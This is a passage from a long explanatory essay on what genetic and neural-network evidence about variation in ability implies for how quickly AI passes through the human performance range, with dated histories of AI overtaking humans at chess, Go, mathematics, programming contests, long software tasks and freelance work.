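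These gains came with losses in both species. Maize kernels can hold more oil or protein only by holding less of something else. Between generations 65 and 100, starch in the high-oil line fell from about 44 to 34 per cent. In broilers, muscle outgrew the skeleton. *In pursuit of a better broiler* explains that the birds reach a market weight of two kilograms at ever younger ages, while their bones still take about 23 to 27 weeks to mature. *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) assessed 51,000 birds at an average age of 40 days. More than a quarter walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could hardly walk at all, even though farmers had already culled some of the worst cases. A review, *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024), found that faster-growing birds also have more skin and heart disorders, suffer more from heat and die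 more often.

Some of this damage occurred because the breeders chose to ignore leg strength and survival. Hill reports that once they also selected for these traits, both improved while the birds' weight kept rising. Side effects of selection can therefore sometimes be reduced, but somebody has to notice them and give up some progress to correct them.

These experiments show that a population's genes can produce more extreme traits than its best individuals have. They are weaker evidence about the limits of intelligence, because storing oil or growing muscle is mostly a matter of quantity, whereas a mind depends on many parts working together. No breeder has shifted an ability comparable to intelligence by 40 SDs.

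### Selection over the past 10,000 years

Ancient DNA shows that human averages can move too, though much more slowly. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. To separate selection from migration and chance, they calculated how closely each person was related to every other, then tested whether the date when someone lived helped predict which genetic variants they carried after accounting for relatedness. Migration and chance cause nearly all changes in the frequency of variants, and they estimate that directional selection accounts for only about 2 per cent.

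They also calculated polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it is associated with a trait in people alive today. The score that predicts intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years (standard error 0.12). The scores for years of schooling and household income also rose. Hundreds of regions of the genome contributed to each trend. Most of the change happened more than about 2,000 years ago, and after that the trend faded towards zero.

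The team worried that hidden differences in ancestry had produced the result, so they retested the schooling trend, for which they had the most data. The trend reappeared when they weighted the variants by their effects in East Asian studies, which can't share an error caused by European ancestry. It also reappeared, less clearly, with weights from family-based studies.

The 0.74 SD rise is in the polygenic score, not in intelligence itself. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Reich, took a rise of one SD to mean that the median person had moved to the 85th percentile. That would be true of the score, but the score captures only part of the genetic influence on the trait. If it explained 10 per cent of the variance in IQ, a rise of 0.74 SDs would predict a gain of about 3.5 IQ points. This figure is only an illustration, because variants that the score misses may also have changed.

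Akbari and colleagues are more cautious still about what changed:

- The weights come from modern industrial societies. For most of the period there were no schools, household incomes or intelligence tests, so selection can't have acted on these traits as researchers now measure them.
- The variants overlap heavily with those for other traits. In particular, many of the variants that raise the intelligence, schooling and income scores also lower traits related to type 2 diabetes, and selection may have acted on body fat or something else.
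- The ancient advantage is unknown. The team tried to find it by splitting the genetics of schooling into cognitive and non-cognitive parts, but both parts showed the trend and the difference between them was not significant.
- The direction of selection can change. In Iceland over the past century, selection lowered the schooling score.

The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* says that a variant may have spread only because it sits next to a useful one. It also says that the results don't mean Europeans evolved to be smarter, and don't show that these changes happened only in the region studied.

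The team found no trend in the score for brain volume, but they could easily have missed a small one. They put the genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling at 0.26. If selection raised the schooling score by 0.63 SDs, as they found, the brain-volume score should have risen by only about 0.16 SDs as a side effect. That is not much more than the standard error of their other estimates.

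The study shows that whatever the score measures was not at a maximum 10,000 years ago, but it can't show how much higher the trait could go. At 0.74 SDs per 10,000 years, a rise of 100 SDs would take about 1.4 million years.

### Why evolution didn't go further

Patel asked Reich why evolution hadn't already maximised intelligence. Patel thought hunter-gatherers should have needed it more than a modern podcaster does, because they had to know how to process food, build shelters and make fire.

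Reich stressed that his answers were speculative. He suggested that few past societies prized intelligence as much as ours does, since the Bible and Homer praise strength, courage, beauty and faith instead. Patel replied that selection on the score seems to have been strongest around the time people were writing the Hebrew Bible. This is a good objection, because the traits authors admire are a poor guide to who has more children.

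Reich also suggested that the score reflects something broader, such as a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. The variants that predict more schooling also predict having a first child later, less obesity and a faster walking pace. Parents can have many children and invest little in each, or have fewer and invest more, and the better strategy depends on conditions. Selection might then make the same variants more common in hard times and less common in times of plenty. This would fit the reversal in Iceland, where Reich says the schooling score fell by about 0.1 SDs in a century. It would also mean that selection never consistently favored higher intelligence, so the present average would be weak evidence of how high intelligence could go.

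Patel then proposed that there might be "more room at the top" for intelligence, because selection had acted more strongly on other traits, especially the immune system. He raised it because AI developers can train their systems to be intelligent without also having to give them an immune system. The evidence for his premise is mixed. Akbari and colleagues found the strongest individual signals in variants that affect immunity, but a few variants with large effects are much easier to detect than thousands with tiny ones. Reich guesses that immune traits were under the most selection, but he warns against concluding that behavioural traits were not.

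Reich agreed that there is more room at the top "for a lot of these traits". He said height could go much further in either direction, and the average of any of these traits would very probably move if natural selection pushed it. But he expected "very strong negatives" from pushing a trait to an extreme, since other things would probably suffer. He didn't say what those negatives would be for intelligence or estimate how far the average could rise before they outweighed the gain.

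## What human variation says about the difficulty of building smarter machines

The argument that AI will pass quickly through the human range rests on three premises: people's brains differ little in design, a small difference in design takes little effort to engineer, and AI developers keep up a steady pace around the human level. For example, suppose developers needed 20 years to get from a chimpanzee's ability to a human's, and two people's brains differed in design by a hundredth as much as a human's and a chimpanzee's. At a steady pace, getting from the less able person's level to the more able person's would take about ten weeks.

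The premise that human brains differ little in design is well supported, because sexual reproduction keeps complicated mechanisms nearly universal. The premise that AI improves at a steady pace is less certain. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote. They have plenty of ordinary writing to learn from, but little by exceptionally able people and none by anyone more able than that. This kind of training could therefore bring a model to a middling human level quickly and then produce smaller gains. Most of the dispute, though, is about whether a small difference in design takes only a small amount of engineering to produce.

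### A yard full of rocket cars

Grace challenges that premise with an analogy. An amateur builder has a yard full of rocket cars that look much the same, though some can do a few hundred miles an hour and others barely move. The builder's own car is still slower than the slowest of them. Because the rocket cars are so similar, the builder expects the homemade car to reach hundreds of miles an hour soon after it reaches two.

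This is a mistake, because a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. It already has nearly all of a fast car's design, so someone who can mend the tank can make it fast in an afternoon. The homemade car has hardly any of that design, and Grace suggests that the same improvement might take two centuries. Similarly, a person of low ability may have a few faults in a brain whose design took evolution hundreds of millions of years, while a machine of equally low ability may be the best its developers know how to build.

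The builder would be right if the homemade car were a part-by-part copy of a rocket car and lacked only the fuel tank, because adding the tank would take it straight to full speed. Similarly, a machine that copied the human brain in enough detail might jump from weak to strong performance after a final repair. But today's developers aren't copying brains in this way, so this exception doesn't apply to their systems.

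Grace also points out that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet AI passed the level of dead humans years ago and didn't then quickly surpass the living. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which matters more than structure. Grace agreed that this difference is important, and replied that brains can therefore look alike but differ greatly in ability. Weak and strong living brains may also differ in ways their anatomy doesn't show.

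### How far the human range should change anyone's mind

She argues more generally that mutation would make people differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the brain. So we would be about equally likely to see people with similar brains differ in ability whether improvement by design is easy or hard.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the step from weak to strong human ability is easy to engineer. Suppose also that people are certain to vary as much as they do if the step is easy, and that there is a 95 per cent chance mutation alone would make them vary that much if it is hard. Learning how much people vary then multiplies the odds that the step is easy, initially 1 to 1, by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. This raises the probability from 50 per cent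 to about 51 per cent.

The table shows how the answer depends on the figure of 95 per cent.

| Chance that people would vary this much even if improvement were hard | Odds multiplied by | Someone who started at 50% moves to | Someone who started at 20% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 | 51% | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 71% |

Grace makes the same point without numbers and adds that the probability in the left-hand column shouldn't be very low. Evidence from biology suggests that it is high, since nearly every trait biologists measure in sexual species varies, and human brain volume varies no more than the volume of other organs. The calculation also counts against inferring a slow takeoff from large differences in human output, because people would differ in output whether AI progress was going to be fast or slow.

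Grace allows that human differences would be informative in one case, if the harm done by a mutation reflected how hard it is to design an improvement of the same size. Suppose evolution made 10,000 equal improvements to the brain after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, and each harmful mutation undoes one of them. Someone with 130 such mutations and someone with 70 would differ by 60 improvements, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Developers who took 20 years to reproduce all 10,000 would need about six weeks for those 60, and the argument for a fast takeoff would work.

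Real mutations don't seem to work this way. Damage to the gene *KDM5B*, for example, impairs mice as well as people, so it doesn't just undo an improvement that only humans have. A mutation can break a part that evolved recently or one that evolved long ago. The harm depends on how much the brain relies on that part, which may have little to do with how hard the part was to design.

### Other explanations for a wide range

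In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Barnett builds on Grace's account. He thinks the brightest people are those who can use the full capacity of their brains, and that people with no "broken parts" would be extremely similar in how well they learn. Nobody is entirely free of faults, so some variation remains even near the top. On this view, human ability ranges downwards from a ceiling, and we can't learn anything from human differences about what lies above it. But Barnett calls the implications for takeoff "non-obvious".

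It is doubtful that intelligence reaches a ceiling once a brain has no defects. In the model that best fits the genetic data, a variant under selection is as likely to raise a trait as to lower it, and the most able people seem to have unusually many variants that each help slightly. Defects may explain why some people can't learn calculus, but they probably don't explain most of the difference between two people who can.

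On Slate Star Codex, Alexander worried instead that mutation explains why people differ, but not why their differences should be large compared with the enormous gap between a mouse and an average person. He tried several other explanations.

One explanation for the range of human skill at chess is that the brain is powerful but evolved for other purposes. It may be like a child's $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. If she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations a second. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players using more of the brain's real power. The human range would then mostly reflect how well people can apply their brains to an unnatural task. A machine built for chess doesn't have this problem, so the human range would be a poor guide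 to its progress. But Alexander noticed that in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, even though driving relies on seeing and moving, which brains evolved to do.

Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and that the average happens to fall within the human range. Alexander found it surprising that this should happen so often. A reader suggested that people compare humans with machines only at tasks where both have a reasonable chance of winning, which excludes tasks like compiling spreadsheets. This seems right, and it means that the tasks in famous contests are a biased sample.

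Alexander's preferred explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that they have plenty of room to differ from one another. He looked for support in the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is two and a half times the gap between mice and chimpanzees, but the proportional increase is smaller, threefold rather than fivefold, so the quotient is weak support for his view.

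### The case from human evolution

Yudkowsky makes his fuller case for a fast takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argues from the history of our species that improving a brain did not become harder as brains improved. This case hardly depends on differences between people.

The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses a lot of energy. If extra thinking had little value, a mutation that let the brain do the same work with fewer neurons would have led selection to favour a smaller brain that used less energy. But brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that better brain algorithms must have made additional neurons more worthwhile. Economists see a similar effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light because each unit of electricity produces more of it.

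The timing of evolution also suggests that the last stretch to modern human intelligence was short. Animal brains are about 600 million years old, and *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, appeared about 1.8 million years ago. If engineering time were proportional to evolutionary time, developers who took 80 years to match *Homo erectus* would need another three months to match modern humans. Yudkowsky, who sees human intelligence as a small addition to chimpanzee intelligence, doesn't assume that engineering and evolutionary time are proportional, but he would be astonished if matching *Homo erectus* took 80 years and getting from there to modern humans took another 90.

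Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger in our recent ancestors, in which case evolution did more design work in those 1.8 million years. Yudkowsky accepts this but argues that the individual improvements can't have become tiny. Even a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and spreading through a population of 500,000 takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly have disappeared. He allows an exception for sexual selection, because if people competed for the cleverest partners, a slight mental advantage could have led to many more children.

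The weakest part of the case is the inference from evolution to engineering. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find every stage easier than evolution did because they can plan ahead. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, for example, because half a wheel is useless. But engineers could find the early stages vastly easier and the last stage only slightly easier, and then spend a large share of their time on the last stage. Yudkowsky considers this possible but sees no particular reason to expect it.

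One reason is that engineers don't meet problems in the order that evolution did. Computers could do arithmetic and play chess long before they could recognise a cat. Language models can write essays and computer programs, although nobody first built a machine that could climb and handle objects as well as a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky foresaw something like this in a footnote, where he wrote that if the second stage did turn out to be as long as the first, he would suppose that developers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like its brain.

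### Small advantages at the top

The mathematician John von Neumann's brain wasn't twice the average size, but he produced far more than twice as much science as the average person. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that something other than brain size can greatly increase output. Someone who expects a fast takeoff could further argue that if only a slight difference in design separated von Neumann from a competent colleague, a slight improvement to an AI at the colleague's level should have an equally large effect.

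Grace's objection applies here too. The colleague may have had the same design with more faults or less practice, so we can't tell from the gap between them how long it would take to design the improvement. But large differences in output still matter for takeoff, because they show how much an improvement would be worth once somebody had made it.

In Shockley's model, output is the product of eight factors. If an AI got 5 per cent better at each factor every year, its output would grow tenfold in about six years, although each factor alone would take 47 years to grow that much.

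Competition makes differences in ability look even larger. A mathematician who proves a theorem a week before a rival gets nearly all the credit, even if the two are almost equally able. An AI only slightly better than the best researchers might make most of the important discoveries in a field, and observers could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was far more intelligent than those researchers.

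### What each biological explanation implies

If faults cause most differences in human intelligence, the range of human intelligence isn't evidence for either a fast or a slow takeoff. Fixing a fault in a good design is quick, but developers may not already have a good design. One reader asked Grace whether computers might quickly become better examples of an existing design. She replied that the leading AI system is by definition the best one anybody has designed, and that it would be strange to have a good design but only broken copies of it. That is mostly right, though developers do sometimes get a sudden improvement by correcting a mistake in their training code.

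If people differ in intelligence because of settings such as brain size, and developers could keep increasing the same setting in AI, this would favour a fast takeoff. For example, AI Impacts says that if people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, this would suggest that enlarging an AI system would improve it a lot. By the earlier estimate, a person's brain would have to nearly double in size to add 45 IQ points. If each doubling of an AI's size also added 45 points, and developers doubled it every year, the AI would go from the equivalent of an IQ of 70 to 160 in two years.

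Human variation in brain size is only weak support for a fast takeoff, because it explains little of the variation in ability and is too small to show what repeated doubling would do. Many design parameters probably also have a best value, and pushing them past it makes performance worse.

AI Impacts also considers the possibility that human intelligence is rising quickly because new improvements to the brain's architecture are spreading. This would suggest such improvements aren't very hard to find, which would favour a fast takeoff. Ancient DNA shows a slow rise in the genetic score for intelligence, but that rise came from small changes in many variants, so it isn't evidence of new architecture.

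Trade-offs such as the extra food a larger brain needs and the harder births it causes explain little of the variation in intelligence among people, so they are little help in predicting how long AI will take to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. They are modest evidence that progress beyond the top will be fast, because most of them don't apply to machines.

If people differ mainly in practice, the speed of takeoff depends on how much time and money a machine needs to practise. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself can go from novice to champion in a single training run, sometimes within hours, once its developers have found a method that works. A machine can't so easily fit a human career's worth of practice into a short time when each attempt takes weeks and costs money, as in treating patients or running a business. Machines would therefore tend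 to cross the human range quickly on tasks that computers can simulate and slowly on many others.

### Variation among neural networks of one design

Researchers can partly test these ideas on neural networks, because they can train the same design many times or damage a finished network in a controlled way. Each training run starts from random values set by a number called a seed. Changing the seed is most like changing the accidents of human brain development, which seem to account for only about three IQ points.

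In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten language models that differed only in their random seed. Each model had seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. The right-hand column of the table shows the spread we would expect if the ten models were equally able and chance decided each answer independently.

| Test | Average score | SD across the ten models | SD as a share of the average | SD from luck alone |
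|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing descriptions of everyday events) | 70.1% | 0.12 points | 0.2% | 0.46 points |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.9% | 0.39 points | 0.5% | 0.98 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 39.7% | 0.87 points | 2.2% | 1.4 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.9% | 1.75 points | 15% | 2.5 points |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 4.1% | 0.52 points | 13% | 0.55 points |

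On the three tests where the models did fairly well, the standard deviation was at most about 2 per cent of the average, compared with 11 to 17 per cent for the human performances that Wechsler collected. The relative spread was much larger on programming and arithmetic, but only because the models got so few answers right that luck alone could have produced it.

The underlying measure of how well a model predicts text also varies little between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model. A difference of that size changes the probability a model typically gives to the correct next word by less than 1 per cent.

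Models with the same score can give different answers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes. Runs of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their agreement on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, did clearly worse than the rest after their training became unstable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, whereas smaller models' predictions never did.

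Other results are less orderly. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on many tests varied greatly among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, although HellaSwag scores stayed fairly stable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that networks of identical design can succeed or fail at some skills. They trained hundreds of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, while others failed almost completely.

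The same split appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. Researchers reset its final layers at random 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of data that included some multiple-choice questions. When these questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, some copies scored almost zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all scored at about that level or above. A design that is only just capable of a skill can therefore produce very unequal results, which may help to explain people's uneven talents. A skill can also seem to appear suddenly in one series of models even if the chance of learning it rises gradually with size.

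Apart from such cases, chance in training produces nothing like the human range. Damage does so easily. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight language models in several ways, including adding random noise, setting weights to zero and removing whole layers. The damage acted roughly like a single dial. If *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is how fragile a task is, the share of the original ability that remains is about

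exp(−*nh*).

Choosing an answer from a list was the least fragile format. Writing the answer out was typically 1.5 times as fragile, and writing it twice in a fixed template was 8 times as fragile. A model that has lost half its ability to choose the right answer therefore keeps about 35 per cent of its ability to write it out and 0.4 per cent of its ability to write it twice in the template. So copies of one network can range from full performance to almost none.

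Different kinds of random damage made models fail at tasks in nearly the same order, with a typical correlation of 0.90. A group of copies with different amounts of damage would show something like g, because copies that did badly at one task would tend to do badly at the others. This fits the suggestion by Penke and colleagues that human g reflects faults that affect the whole brain, but doesn't prove it. The pattern was less reliable for long answers, such as multi-step reasoning and code.

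These damaged models illustrate Grace's rocket cars well. If someone damages a large model until it performs like a small one, they can restore it in minutes by reloading the original weights. The small model has no better version to reload, so its developers have to train one.

Some parts of a network matter more than others. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have trouble finding words, often after a stroke. When the researchers added noise to some of a model's units, the results varied by about 5 per cent depending on which units they chose, compared with about 24 per cent when they set units to zero. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a set of four neurons where disabling up to three did mild harm, but disabling all four made the model useless. The harm from several faults isn't always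 the sum of the harm from each, which is another reason to doubt calculations that add up the effects of human mutations far beyond the normal range.

Damaging a trained network resembles a brain injury more than a mutation. A mutation is present while the brain grows and learns, so development can partly compensate for it. Randomly changing a network's architecture or training procedure before training it would better test how faults affect a shared design.

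AI Impacts argues that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, whereas adding a random part doesn't make it better. Large language models are a partial exception. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to all the weights of trained models and looked for copies that had improved. These were very rare for small models but common enough for large ones that trying thousands of changes, keeping the best 50 copies and combining their answers by vote worked about as well as standard methods of further training. Some of the improvement came from better reasoning and some only from better-formatted answers.

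The changes that most improved a copy at one task tended to make it worse at others. Random changes are therefore an easy way to improve a large model at a particular task, which could shorten the crossing time for that task, but they haven't produced a model that is better at everything. They also don't work for every model or every task. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar search that tried 300 changes per model and retested the best 20 on new questions. For school arithmetic problems, the search found real improvements in 12 of 18 models, and on average only about four of the 20 changes still helped on the new questions. For three other behaviours, it found no real improvements in any model.

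## How long AI has taken to pass from weak to best human performance

Human biology is weak evidence about how quickly machines will pass through the human range, but AI has already passed through it on several tasks, and people have worked out the dates for some of them. The measured time depends on how one defines weak human performance and beating the best, and the choice of definitions can change it by decades.

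### Choosing the start and end points

Computers took 49 years to cross the human range in chess, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The count starts in 1957, when a program had a rating of about 800, typical of a human beginner. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 and the best human, Garry Kasparov, had 2,851. Many people would end the count at 40 years, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. Programs played at expert level by about 1978, so going from expert level to Deep Blue's win took about 19 years.

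The start date is also uncertain. It comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't seem to have given a source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1,000 in about 1950.

Hardly anybody does image recognition competitively, so estimates of human performance rest on a few people. In the ImageNet contest, software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and gets five guesses at each. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based its untrained level on five people, whose error rates ranged from 11 to 26 per cent, with a median of 19. It based its trained level on the better of two people who had practised on hundreds of images. That person's error rate was 5.1 per cent. A neural network passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, and another passed the trained person three years later, in 2015,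 with 4.5 per cent.

A separate project, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, treats the same 5.1 per cent as the human average. It counts twice that error rate as beginner level and half of it as superhuman, which moves the crossing to 2013–2017. The figure comes from one practised person, whose performance is the top of the human range in the other history. Nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of training.

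### The older histories

The table lists the most carefully dated cases of AI passing from weak to best human performance. These transitions ended between 1994 and about 2017, and nearly all the programs could do only one thing.

| Task | Weak human level | Best human level | Years | Main weakness of the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | The early rating has no known source |
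| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | 38 | The human champion withdrew through illness |
| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Early programs had no official ratings |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | 20 | The program beat a strong professional, not the best player |
| Limit hold'em poker | 1997 | 2015 | 18 | The count starts with a better-than-average player |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 2016 | 20 | The first program was already close to expert level |
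| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Six people define the whole human range |

In draughts, the program Chinook became world champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because he had cancer. Chinook never beat him, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Researchers worked out perfect play from the opening position in 2007. If 2007 was the first year a machine was certainly at least as good as Tinsley, AI took 51 years to go from weak to best human play.

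*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on the odds between two versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017, but three games are weak evidence of which player was stronger. By October, a new version was winning 89 games in 100 against the May version. The new version would therefore have been the favourite against Ke Jie even if he could have beaten the May version in eight games out of nine.

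Go programs took thirty years to pass from weak to best human play, but they improved unevenly. From the early 1990s, they stayed near the level of a casual player for well over a decade. A new search method then brought them to strong amateur play, and AlphaGo took about two years to get from there to the level of the best human players.

For StarCraft, a video game of military strategy, Korzekwa (2020) dates the start of AI's progress from weak to best human performance using private conversations with people who write programs that play it. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who finished about 13th in that year's world championship series. The comparison also depends on the rules, because a program that can give commands faster than any human has an advantage that has little to do with strategy.

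Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs, is the only medical case. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the dates it lists are twenty years apart. The 1996 program detected 88 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 82 per cent for eye specialists, but it wrongly flagged 16.5 per cent of healthy patients, compared with the specialists' 5 per cent. By 2016 a Google program detected 97.5 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 6.6 per cent of healthy patients. AI therefore took twenty years to go from the level of a slightly substandard specialist to that of a good one. An untrained person would have done far worse than the 1996 program, so those twenty years don't cover the full range of human performance.

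Chess is the best case for comparing progress inside the human range with progress above it, because one kind of rating covers both. Programs took 49 years to cross the human range, gaining about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year. They gained another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. Ratings from different lists and periods aren't strictly comparable, but the pace seems to have been much the same, which fits Bostrom's suggestion that AI progress might not slow down at the human level.

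### Mathematics and programming since 2021

AI has crossed the range of human performance much faster in recent cases. In October 2021, OpenAI tested a version of its language model GPT-3 on school arithmetic word problems. It got 55 per cent right, while a small sample of children aged nine to twelve got 60 per cent.

In the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of problems from American high-school competitions. The best language models they tested got about 7 per cent right. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 per cent. Google's Minerva reached 50 per cent in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95 per cent in September 2024. AI went from the student's level to the medallist's in a little over two years.

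Progress on the olympiad itself took slightly longer. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a silver medal, though they needed up to three days for a single problem, while contestants get four and a half hours for three. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35, enough for gold, within the contest's time limit. About 26 students still did better, five of them with full marks.

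AI then began to solve problems that no mathematician had solved. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

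AI took four years and seven months to go from solving children's word problems to finding a result that mathematicians had failed to find for 80 years. The interval is 62 years if we start from 1964, when Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved some school algebra problems written in simple English. The end point is also debatable, because although these proofs put AI above the best humans at answering certain hard questions, people posed all of those questions, and posing good ones is also part of mathematics.

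Programming contests followed a similar course. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode placed near the middle of the field in contests on the website Codeforces. Three years and seven months later, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11. But two months before that, a human had beaten OpenAI's program in a ten-hour contest on problems where contestants look for a good answer because nobody can find the perfect one.

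AlphaCode reached the middle of the field by generating a vast number of candidate programs for each problem and filtering them. General language models reached that level later but then improved much faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a Codeforces rating of 808, higher than 11 per cent of human competitors. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had a rating of 2,724, higher than 99.8 per cent. That gain of about 1,900 points took seven months, whereas chess programs took 49 years to gain 2,100. Chess and Codeforces points measure different things, but the difference in speed is still large.

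This seven-month jump on Codeforces is the closest recorded case to the rapid passage that Yudkowsky's diagram suggests. But a competitor in the 11th percentile can already program, which most people can't, so the jump covers only the upper part of the human range. It also came with a new training method, in which the developers rewarded a model for reasoning its way to answers that a computer could check.

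### Longer tasks and paid work

Contest problems are short and self-contained. To measure AI on longer work, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compares it with the time people need. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and recorded which tasks each model could complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the horizon, the fitted chance of success has the form

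1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of 20 hours succeeds half the time on 20-hour tasks and four times in five on 5-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and they now double about every 3.6 months. In January 2026 one forecaster guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided within weeks that this was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The original guess was close, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

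The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of uncertainty in METR's data on how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, changing a 27-hour horizon to 62 or 12 hours.

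Doublings of an AI's time horizon, like IQ points, are not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

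Another limitation of time horizons is that they measure the length of tasks AI can do, not where AI falls within the human range. A weak programmer might never finish a 27-hour task, however long they had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers were professionals with about five years' experience, but lacked the background knowledge of someone in the job. Kinniment and colleagues report a result that is more useful for the human range, which is that models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

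Paid work is a harder test. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents' work on 240 real freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

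The thirteen-month rise also doesn't measure how long AI took to pass from weak to best human performance, because the index compares AI with one competent freelancer per project rather than with the weakest and best humans. A score of 41.3 per cent means that AI reaches a professional standard on about two projects in five, but it doesn't show whether AI would beat the best freelancer on any of them.

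### Where AI still falls short

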